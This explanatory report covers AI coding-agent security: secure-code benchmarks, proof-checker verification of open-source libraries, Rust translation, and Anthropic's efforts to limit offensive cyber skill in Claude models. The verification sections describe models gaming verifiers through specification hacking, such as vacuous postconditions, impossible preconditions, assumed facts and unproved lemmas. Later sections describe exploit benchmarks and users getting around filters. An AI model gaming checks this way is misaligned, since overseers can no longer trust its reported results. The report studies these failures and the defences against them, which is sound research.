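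Six leading agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16% to 25%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of working and secure code, at 25.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 89.1% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs had the flaw. At this rate, which is close to the one in the first row of the judge table, false alarms are a minor problem, and the greater danger is that a judge approves vulnerable code.

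One failure shows how code can pass ordinary tests and still be insecure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines, created its own tests, found and fixed a bug, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code read the uploaded data with a library's default settings, which let a file choose what kind of object the program creates, so it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed.

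Newer models do better, but they still fail to write secure code for most tasks. On a separate benchmark from Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, the best agent in April 2026 wrote secure code for 24.0% of tasks (Endor Labs, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 34.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 36.9% (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*). The best functional score rose from 84.9% to 87.2% over the same period, so security is improving faster, though from a much lower level.

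Part of the problem is that models don't use what they know about secure coding. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for code that was "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 to 17 points, with little change in functional correctness. DeepSeek's model gained only one point. For three of the four models, the gain was several times what SecCoderX's training produced in its small models, although the benchmarks differ. *SecureVibe* found that its least detailed security hints barely helped, while hints that included inputs to trigger the flaw helped more.

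The reminder also did little for some kinds of flaw. Without it, the six agents wrote secure, working code in 34% of memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a local check, compared with 0.7% for flaws that expose private information and 2.4% for flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests to forbidden addresses. Preventing the last two kinds requires a policy on which data to withhold and which addresses to refuse. The task doesn't include that policy, so the agent has to guess it, as would a judge that sees only the code.

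*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on C and C++ projects. Every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. SecCoderX's tasks are self-contained, so its training gives a model no practice at working beside insecure code without copying it.

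## Rewarding proofs that code is safe: the verification of 123 open-source libraries

Learned judges and simulated attacks can both miss vulnerabilities. A proof checker can give a stronger guarantee. It takes a program, a specification and a proof, and checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. If it accepts the proof, the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers, including untested ones.

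### How a short argument covers every input

Patch A to the comment reader shows how this works. Let n be the comment's stated length and m the number of bytes left in the buffer. The patched program returns an error whenever n is greater than m. In any run that reaches the copy, n is therefore at most m, and copying n bytes stays inside the buffer. This reasoning applies to every file, so it covers all 500,500 combinations that made the original program read too far.

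Loops need an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. If the program copies one byte at a time, a suitable invariant is that it has copied at most n bytes. This holds after any number of passes, so the proof doesn't grow with the file.

On the original program, the same proof fails at the copy, because the code guarantees only that n is at most 1,000, not that n is at most m. Anyone looking for values where n exceeds m will soon find a case such as n = 200 and m = 10, which is a PoV. A failed proof can thus help someone find a flaw, but it may only mean that whoever wrote the proof overlooked an argument.

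*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of formal verification tool. With a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a person or a model writes the proof and the software checks every step. Verification languages such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, attach the specification to the code and use automated solvers for the routine logic.

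Language models suit this work because an invalid proof does little harm. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations don't matter, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

A proof checker accepts no program that violates the specification, but it rejects a correct program if the model can't find a proof. These false rejects make rewards rare when training a weak model. Replaying an exploit has the opposite weakness, since it accepts every correct patch but also some wrong ones.

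### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem applied this method to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project used an existing model and was not a training run.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so each already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, and it implies a claim that the library won't fail whatever the bytes are. The project stated that claim as a theorem about the compiled test program P:

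$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } P(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 fuzz-test programs, and Rocq's core checked them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Either total is too long for anyone to read, but a reviewer has to read only the theorem and the definitions it relies on.

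Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs, and Claude had to fix the code before it could prove those theorems. According to OpenNET, it found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

For those libraries, the guarantee applies to the patched version, so users of the official release benefit only once its maintainers adopt the fix. The theorem also can't show that a patch is good, since even patch C, which disables comments, would satisfy it.

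EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Anthropic compares it with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison is uneven because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets a full functional specification, whereas the library proofs show only that test programs don't fail. Comparing the time taken also leaves out the cost of computing.

Two smaller parts of the project come closer to seL4's standard. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published specification, RFC 1950. Claude also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of over 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining 850 or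 so were known edge cases.

### What the library proofs assume

Because of the 64 MB limit, the theorem would not cover the libxml2 flaw that needs an input larger than two gigabytes. It also would not cover any code that the fuzz test never calls, which was most of the code in GStreamer.

The theorem also assumes a simplified computer, in which each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with all its libraries built in, a fixed memory limit and a mathematical model of Linux. OpenNET lists threading, libraries loaded while the program runs, and hardware that doesn't work as specified among the risks the theorem doesn't cover.

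Proofs about compiled code avoid the common assumption that the compiler translated the source correctly, but each proof covers only one set of machine instructions. A RISC-V proof doesn't automatically apply to most desktop computers and servers, because they use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.

Work has begun on x86, which Leip (2026) describes as notably harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* presents a machine-checked proof about a whole Linux process running one x86 program. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also proves properties of compiled code, according to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

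Bugs in verified software tend to turn up in the parts that the proof doesn't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which Claude helped to run a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The application code produced no memory errors. The test found two bugs, both outside the proofs, and one was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

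### Training with a proof checker as the oracle

The first large demonstration that a model can learn from a proof checker came in mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Software is harder in that the model must write a program as well as a proof, and there are far fewer verified programs than verified theorems to learn from.

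Tan used GRPO to train open models to write Dafny programs. Each task included a specification, and the model supplied the missing code. The reward depended on whether the complete program compiled and passed the verifier. On tasks adapted from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

Much of this apparent success was false because the model had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications, which Tan calls specification hacking. For example, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial.

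This may also explain why the success rate rose quickly in training despite starting so low. The small Gemma model in the NIST and Grenoble experiments started at a similar rate and learned nothing useful. A loophole that works on many tasks gives a weak model frequent rewards, and the updates reinforce the loophole.

Tan removed the tasks with weak or exploitable specifications and let the model see the verifier's messages and revise its answer over several turns. On the cleaned set, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This result is much better evidence of skill than the earlier 58.1%, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much of the first result was cheating, because both the tasks and the training method had changed.

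Better use of the verifier also improves results without training. Tan built a harness that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals and sends the checker's errors to a model that revises the proof. It raised one model's pass rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. Both percentages are multiples of 1/13, so the gain may be as few as three tasks. On a larger benchmark, the harness solved 7 of 42 tasks that the model had previously failed. Results remained weak on a benchmark made from a real cryptographic library, where a proof depends on many others in the same project.

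*AlphaVerus* instead addresses the shortage of examples by building up its own. It repeatedly translates programs into Verus from a language with more verified code, and uses the verifier's feedback to improve its translations.

### How to satisfy a checker without proving anything

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition, marked `requires` in Dafny, states what must be true when the function starts. The postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what must be true when it finishes. The checker confirms that:

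$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{pre}(x)\Rightarrow \text{post}(x,P(x))$$

If the precondition is never true, or the postcondition is always true, the formula holds for every program P. A model that is allowed to edit the specification can therefore pass without solving anything, and several other tricks also work.

| Trick | Example for the comment reader | Why the proof passes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty postcondition | `ensures true` | every result satisfies it |
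| Impossible precondition | `requires false` | no input meets it, so nothing needs proof |
| Assumed fact | `assume n <= m` | the missing step becomes a premise |
| Altered program | delete the copy | the proof concerns different code |
| Weakened postcondition | "the text has at most 1,000 bytes" | the statement is true but permits the wrong text |

Assumed lemmas are a version of the third trick. A lemma is an intermediate result that a larger proof relies on, and proof assistants let a user state one now and prove it later. A model can move all the hard parts of a proof into such a lemma and never prove it.

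*Re:Form* (2025) documents the problem in training. The model had to write specifications for Dafny code. It received one reward if the specification compiled and another if the verifier found it consistent with the code. The model responded with weak specifications that were trivially true.

The researchers added a third reward based on logical containment. One specification is at least as strong as another if it applies to every input the other does and every result it allows is also allowed by the other. "The text has at most 1,000 bytes" allows everything that "the text is exactly what the file contains" allows, and more, so it is weaker. A checker can prove this relation, so a trainer can compare a model's specification with a trusted one even if the wording is completely different.

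*SpecRL* (2026) blocks the cruder tricks by giving a specification zero if it contains an `assume` statement, changes the original program, or consists of a vacuous condition such as `ensures true`. Otherwise, a vacuous specification that passes would outscore a serious attempt that fails.

The penalty keeps group comparison from reinforcing vacuous specifications. A group with only vacuous and failed attempts produces no update.

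Another remedy is to audit the specification before training and freeze it during training, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does, so that a verified program has to solve the given problem. Freezing the specification stops the model from rewriting its conditions, but only the audit addresses gaps that were there from the start, like those that Tan's model exploited.

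### A verified program that anyone can read from

A gap in a specification can also leave a security hole when nobody is cheating. Suppose a service stores private documents, each with a list of permitted readers. A developer asks for a function that returns a document by number and specifies it in Dafny:

```dafny
method Read(user: User, i: int) returns (text: string)
  requires 0 <= i < |docs|
  ensures text == docs[i].text
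{
  text := docs[i].text;
}
```

The precondition keeps the index i within the list, so the function never reads outside it. The postcondition requires the function to return exactly the text of document i. The verifier correctly accepts the program, but the function never checks `user`, so anybody can read any document.

The missing rule is easy to add once someone thinks of it:

```dafny
  ensures text == (if user in docs[i].readers
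                   then docs[i].text else "")
```

The original code now fails verification, and the model has to add a permission check. A checker enforces this policy as strictly as it enforces memory safety, but it can't infer from the code that the documents were meant to be private.

The corrected version also depends on assumptions. If another part of the service lets people choose their own user name, the documents are still exposed even though the proof holds.

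### Who writes the specification, and how to score it

The library project relied on fuzz tests that developers had already written, which showed which functions to call and what counted as failure. Reusing them saved a lot of work, but few security properties have such tests.

Writing specifications from scratch tends to become the slowest step in verification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found the definitions and theorem statements harder to produce than the proofs. People had to check every line against the intended meaning in a research paper, and Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read. The team spent most of its time revising them until an auditor could follow them.

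Succinct also develops SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. A bug came to light after its core components had been formally verified in Lean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) lists what a user of a formally verified system must still trust: the specifications, the process that extracts a formal model from the real system, the statements of the theorems, and the axioms behind them.

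The extraction step deserves particular attention when an AI does it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case where Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote part of Anthropic's agent software in Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about the formal copy a model writes doesn't show that the original code is correct. The proof won't cover any awkward case that the copy omits.

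Testing can narrow that gap. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting a proof, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code the project aims to cover. The work also led to 418 bug reports, around 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

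Python has no precise written definition, so the project's specification starts from CPython's behaviour. A specification based on a program's behaviour can inherit the program's mistakes, as can the tests in Xiaomi's CodeMidas tasks.

Where the right behaviour is known for some inputs, a trainer can score a specification with examples. *SpecRL* uses tests to reward completeness, meaning how well a specification rules out wrong results. A simple score of this kind would be:

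$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{right results accepted}}{\text{all right results}}\times\frac{\text{wrong results rejected}}{\text{all wrong results}}$$

Suppose a trainer has ten comment files with the right result for each, and ten wrong results. Four of the wrong results are empty even though the comment is valid, as with patch C. The other six have text of the right length but with altered letters. All three specifications below accept the ten right results.

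| Postcondition | Wrong results rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The text has at most 1,000 bytes | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| The text has the stated length | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| The text equals the stated number of bytes from the file | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The score gives partial credit without rewarding an empty specification. But a model that saw the examples could score 1 with a specification that lists the ten files and their results and covers no other file. This is a variant of patch B's trick, so the examples have to stay hidden. They also test only what the program returns, so they would not reveal that a function gives the right document to the wrong person.

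### Translating C into Rust

A memory-safe language gives part of this protection without a separate proof. In Rust, each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler tracks how long every reference to it may be used. The compiler rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it or release it twice. If it can't verify a condition in advance, such as whether an index lies within an array, it inserts a check that runs with the program.

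If the comment reader were written in safe Rust, the malicious file would stop the program with an error instead of exposing 190 bytes of memory, but an attacker could still take the service down. The library theorem is stronger than Rust's guarantee here because it requires a normal exit.

Rewriting old C code by hand would take a huge amount of work. In 2024, DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme to automate the job. It is meant to produce code that matches a skilled Rust developer's in quality and style. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has since introduced its own translator project, according to OpenNET.

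How a C program is translated into Rust affects how safe the result is. Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks blocks where a programmer may use raw pointers or call C functions, and where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. A mechanical translation that keeps C's pointers needs these blocks almost everywhere, so it compiles as Rust but adds little protection. Well-written Rust replaces the pointers with references that the compiler can check, which often means redesigning how the program stores its data.

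A trainer could reward a translation only if it compiles with `unsafe` forbidden and behaves like the original program on a set of tests. Neither check needs a specification or a proof, and the original program can supply the expected results, so translation is much easier to score than verification.

Rust's setting that forbids `unsafe` applies to one package and not to the libraries it uses, so a model could get past this gate by moving the dangerous code into a dependency. A strict ban would also reject programs that need a few unsafe blocks, for example to control hardware. Proofs would add most in those blocks, since the compiler already checks the rest.

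Tests taken from the C program also reproduce its errors. If a test records what the old comment reader returned for a malformed file, a safe translation fails that test because it doesn't return the leaked bytes.

A model could even reproduce a memory flaw in entirely safe Rust. Suppose the translation keeps every user's file in one large array and uses positions in the array as pointers. A false comment length could then make the program return part of the next user's file. The code would still compile and pass the inserted checks, because each position is inside the array, and it would pass tests that use one file at a time. To prevent this, a grader would have to look at how the program stores its data, as Xiaomi's graders looked at the quality of passing patches.

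### Flaws outside both methods

Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors, but that claim is too broad. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have published similar figures for their own products, which contain a lot of C and C++. Web applications are mostly written in memory-safe languages and have other kinds of flaws.

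Wrong permissions, as in the document service, are one such kind, and flawed protocols are another. If a login message contains nothing that changes between sessions, an attacker can record it and send it again. A program proved to implement that protocol correctly can still let the attacker in. Timing can also reveal secrets. A password check that stops at the first wrong character always returns the right answer, but an attacker can tell from its running time how many characters were correct.

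Formal methods can deal with many of these problems if the specification describes the attacker, the protocol or the running time. A Strange Attractor includes authentication bypasses and cryptographic flaws among the targets. But somebody must first state the rules the software should follow, and for much software nobody has. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

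The easiest properties to prove are also the ones that coding agents already handle best. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, agents did far better at memory safety than at keeping information private. Safe Rust or a no-crash theorem would help with memory safety but do almost nothing for privacy.

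## Does defensive training make models better attackers? Anthropic's changes to Claude's cyber training

Offensive spillover is attack skill that a model gains from training meant for defence or for general coding. Learning to prove that code is safe teaches a model little about breaking into it, but learning to repair a flaw teaches it more, because the model has to understand how the flaw arises, as an attacker does.

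Anthropic has tried three ways of dealing with the risk that defensive training makes models better attackers. In 2025, it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws but avoided work that clearly favours attackers. In April 2026, it tried to selectively lower the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7. By that summer, it was leaving cyber tasks out of training. The models also improved in many other ways over this period, so their scores can't isolate the effect of each approach, but they give some idea of how far a developer can separate attack from defence.

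### Which skills attackers and defenders share

A defender repairing the invented comment reader and an attacker exploiting it both have to understand how it handles lengths, notice the missing check, and write a file that triggers the bad read. The defender then adds a check and tests it. The attacker looks for a service that runs the program, tries to make it leak something more valuable than 190 arbitrary bytes, and uses the leaked data to get further in.

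| Skill | Use in defence | Use in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding unfamiliar code | tracing a flaw to its cause | spotting a likely weakness |
| Finding flaws in source code | repairing them before release | choosing a way in |
| Writing a PoV | checking a patch | a starting point for an exploit |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | auditing software supplied without source code | attacking that software |
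| Turning a crash into control of a program | proving that a flaw is serious | running the attacker's own commands |
| Moving through a network | testing an organisation's defences | reaching its data or equipment |

Repairing software depends on understanding code, finding flaws in it and writing PoVs, which are skills attackers also use. Building exploits and moving through networks are easier to separate from defensive work, because a model can repair software well without practising either.

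Offensive and defensive skills overlap. Professional testers break into networks for their owners, and even skill at reading patches can help an attacker. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, along with the patch that fixes it, and tests whether the model can write an exploit.

Anthropic's rules for users follow roughly the same line. According to *Section 3*, a summary of cyber tests on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as dual use and developing exploits as high-risk dual use. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5 let anyone search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, because people who lack the source code are more often attackers.

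### Training Sonnet 4.5 for defence

Before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, a small team there worked on finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them, and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided advanced exploitation and malware, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025).

Most of the tests that Anthropic then ran measure skills that an attacker could use. One of them, Cybench, consists of challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to recover hidden text. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. In one challenge, the model had to extract malware from recorded network traffic, then decompile and decrypt it. The model took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

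On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 triggered 28.9% of known flaws on a budget of $2 per flaw. With 30 attempts per flaw, at a total cost of about $45, it triggered 66.7%. The model also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of projects on a single attempt, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found them in over 33% of projects.

Being able to make many easy attempts helps attackers more than defenders here, because a crash immediately identifies which of 30 inputs worked, but there is no equally simple way to tell which of 30 patches are correct.

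Anthropic's only test of repair was preliminary. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a patch for each CyberGym flaw from a description of the flaw and information about the crash. Claude then compared each patch with the one human developers had written, and judged 15% equivalent in meaning.

This comparison produces false rejects because a flaw can have several correct repairs. In the comment reader, the developers' patch returns an error when a comment's stated length exceeds the bytes left. Another correct patch could copy only the remaining bytes and return a shortened comment. Both patches stop the bad read and handle valid files the same way, but they respond differently to a malformed file, so a judge looking for equivalence would reject the second one. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. The comparison may also produce false accepts, because Claude graded its own work and people checked only a sample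 of the highest-scoring patches.

The 15% repair figure depends on matching a particular answer, while the 66.7% attack figure counts a task as solved if running the program confirms that any of 30 attempts succeeded. So they don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was four times better at attack than at repair.

The scores also don't show how much the defensive training contributed. The team had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so some improvement on CyberGym was intended. But Anthropic describes the attack skills of earlier Claude models as by-products of making generally useful assistants. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have needed to compare Sonnet 4.5 with a version trained the same way, but without the security training.

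### Trying to lower the cyber skills of Opus 4.7

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source libraries. Anthropic's researchers set the goal, and the model chose its own methods. Anthropic acknowledged that the same skill could help attackers.

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, because of its cyber skills. It then released the less capable Opus 4.7 to everyone. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic had experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills while leaving its other skills intact. A commentator in ITPro couldn't recall another developer deliberately weakening one of its leading models in this way.

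The published scores don't show whether Anthropic's training changes worked. On expert-level security tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder. But Mythos Preview was generally more capable, so it would probably have scored higher even without the changes.

Opus 4.7 triggered 73.1% of the known flaws in CyberGym, according to an OpenAI chart cited in SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. *Section 3* gives 67% for Opus 4.6, but the two figures may come from different harnesses, so they don't establish that Opus 4.7 is better at this. They do make it unlikely that Anthropic's attempt to weaken the model's cyber skills greatly reduced its ability to trigger known flaws.

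Skills that attack and defense share are probably the hardest to reduce selectively. Training that discourages a model from explaining how a memory error works would also make it worse at repairing that error. Exploit building overlaps less with repair, so a trainer has a better chance of reducing that skill without weakening defensive ones.

### Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5

Anthropic next described Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as a model not optimised for cyber capabilities. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 went further, stating that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvement.

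The word "deliberately" leaves room for incidental cyber training, since ordinary coding tasks drawn from public projects include crashes to debug and security fixes to reproduce. The policy might also be narrower than the card's wording suggests. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes Anthropic as avoiding direct training on *offensive* tasks, which would leave it free to train on repair.

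Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, a stronger model that it hadn't released to the general public. Anthropic switched off the safeguards that block harmful requests so the scores would reflect the models' underlying skill.

- OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after Google's service, asks a model to find a flaw in a fully patched project and exploit it. It has about 830 starting points in 228 projects. A memory-safety crash earns 0.2, and taking control of what the program does next earns 1.
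- Firefox 147 supplies crashes of 50 types in an old version of the browser. The model makes 250 attempts to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test omits the browser's sandbox and several other defences.
- ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, with ten attempts at each.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks that go through several stages on a company's network. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

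The table includes results that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 in September.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
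| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | – |

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but produced 59% as many full exploits in Firefox. It reached the top OSS-Fuzz score on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The omission seems to have held back exploitation more than discovery. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as intended.

But Opus 5 also produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and 99 full exploits on ExploitBench compared with Opus 4.8's two. Whether or not Opus 4.8 had cyber training, leaving deliberate cyber training out of Opus 5 didn't prevent a large rise in the skill that the omission was meant to restrain.

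### How much the omission explains

Anthropic's general capability index somewhat supports the idea that the omission mattered. The index, which combines many benchmarks, put Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, with wide, overlapping margins of error. If the two models were about equally capable overall, general skill doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much better at writing exploits.

Model size might explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Xiaomi's Flash and Pro scored about the same on triggering known flaws, but Pro scored three times as high on ExploitGym, even though Xiaomi hadn't left security tasks out of Flash's training. A smaller model may reach its limit sooner on long, intricate tasks. The cyber section of the Opus 5 card also doesn't describe what security training Mythos 5 received, so it is unclear exactly what training Opus 5 lacked.

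The apparent equality in finding flaws is also doubtful. All three of the stronger models scored between 78.7% and 80.0% on OSS-Fuzz. Mythos 5.1 was far better than Mythos 5 at building exploits, yet it found slightly fewer flaws. Discovery may have stopped improving, but the scores would look the same if the last fifth of the targets were very hard or impossible. In that case, Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws without scoring higher.

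In the Firefox test, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. Anthropic cites this as further evidence that the models are close in their ability to find flaws. But the test gives the models the crashes, and partial progress means controlling one of the processor's registers, which is an early step in exploiting a flaw that somebody else has already found.

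The Firefox totals also count attempts, not distinct flaws, and a model may choose which crash to develop into an exploit. *Firefox 147*, a summary of an earlier round of this test, reports that Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. A sixfold rise in successful attempts could therefore come from a model learning to exploit a few more bugs reliably. ExploitBench, which spreads its attempts evenly over 41 flaws, is better evidence of a broad improvement.

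The strongest challenge to Anthropic's account came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a second network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It didn't complete an attack on a simulated industrial plant.

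These networks were small and had no active defenders. Even so, Opus 5 approached the level of Mythos 5 without deliberate training in moving through a network, which should be among the skills easiest to separate from repair. Attacking a network also uses general skills, such as planning a long task, keeping track of what has failed and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic's CyScenarioBench results show a clearer gap between the two models, so how close they appear depends partly on the test.

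Anthropic decided what to leave out of training, designed or helped to design several of the tests, and sells the resulting model. It therefore has an interest in showing that this widely available model is less dangerous than the one it withholds. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and it published the institute's less flattering assessment in full.

Opus 5 also helped security researchers in a real intrusion, reaching some of OpenAI's internal systems in under three days, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026). Skilled people directed the work, so the episode doesn't measure what the model could do alone, but it shows that a model can help experienced attackers without being specially trained to do so.

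### Opus 5.5 and limits on use

The gap lasted about two months. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. The summary of those evaluations doesn't state whether training left out cyber tasks, although the equivalent summary for Opus 5 did. It is unclear from the summary whether Anthropic changed its policy or found that leaving out those tasks no longer limited the model's cyber performance.

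The Japanese news report *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026) gives CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. In July, Anthropic had reported 33.7% for Opus 5 on the benchmark's nine challenges. The 19-point difference for the same model suggests that the test conditions changed, so only scores from the same round are comparable.

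The brief delay is consistent with Ho's estimate, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If the most advanced model leads by months, holding back a cheaper one can't gain much more time than that, unless the developer also slows its general progress.

Anthropic now relies mainly on limiting what people can do with a finished model. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every request and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which decides whether to block them. With Opus 5.5, many security requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic exempts some verified defenders from its blocks. Sonnet 5.5 was the first of the mid-sized Sonnet models to have the limits Anthropic had developed for its strongest models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude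 Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*).

Such limits leave the skill in the model. Without the extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A thief who copied the weights, or a user who got around the filters, could use all of its skill. Training choices are harder to evade this way, so they would be valuable if they worked.

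### What a partial reduction is worth

Even a training choice that works may reduce an attack skill without removing it. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training data include material on cyberattacks. The version with the material scores 90% on a hacking test, and the version without it scores 80%.

The omission has doubled the failure rate, from 10% to 20%, but an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, two tries at 80% would succeed at least once in 96% of cases, compared with 90% for a single try by the stronger version. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, so the omission would probably offer more protection than this calculation implies.

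Training choices matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then run the model without the developer's filters. They can also train it further on attack material. Testing the released model doesn't show how quickly this training would restore the missing attack skill.

### How to measure spillover properly

The results for Opus 5 concern leaving cyber training out. Whether *adding* defensive training creates attack skill is a separate question, and a fair test needs at least three copies of the same model. One gets no further training. Another gets ordinary coding tasks, and a third gets security repair tasks with the same amount of compute. If A is a score for attack skill, the spillover specific to repair is:

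$$\text{spillover}=A(\text{after repair training})-A(\text{after coding training})$$

Invented scores show why the copy trained on coding matters.

| Further training | Repair score | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| Ordinary coding | 38 | 16 |
| Security repair | 55 | 18 |

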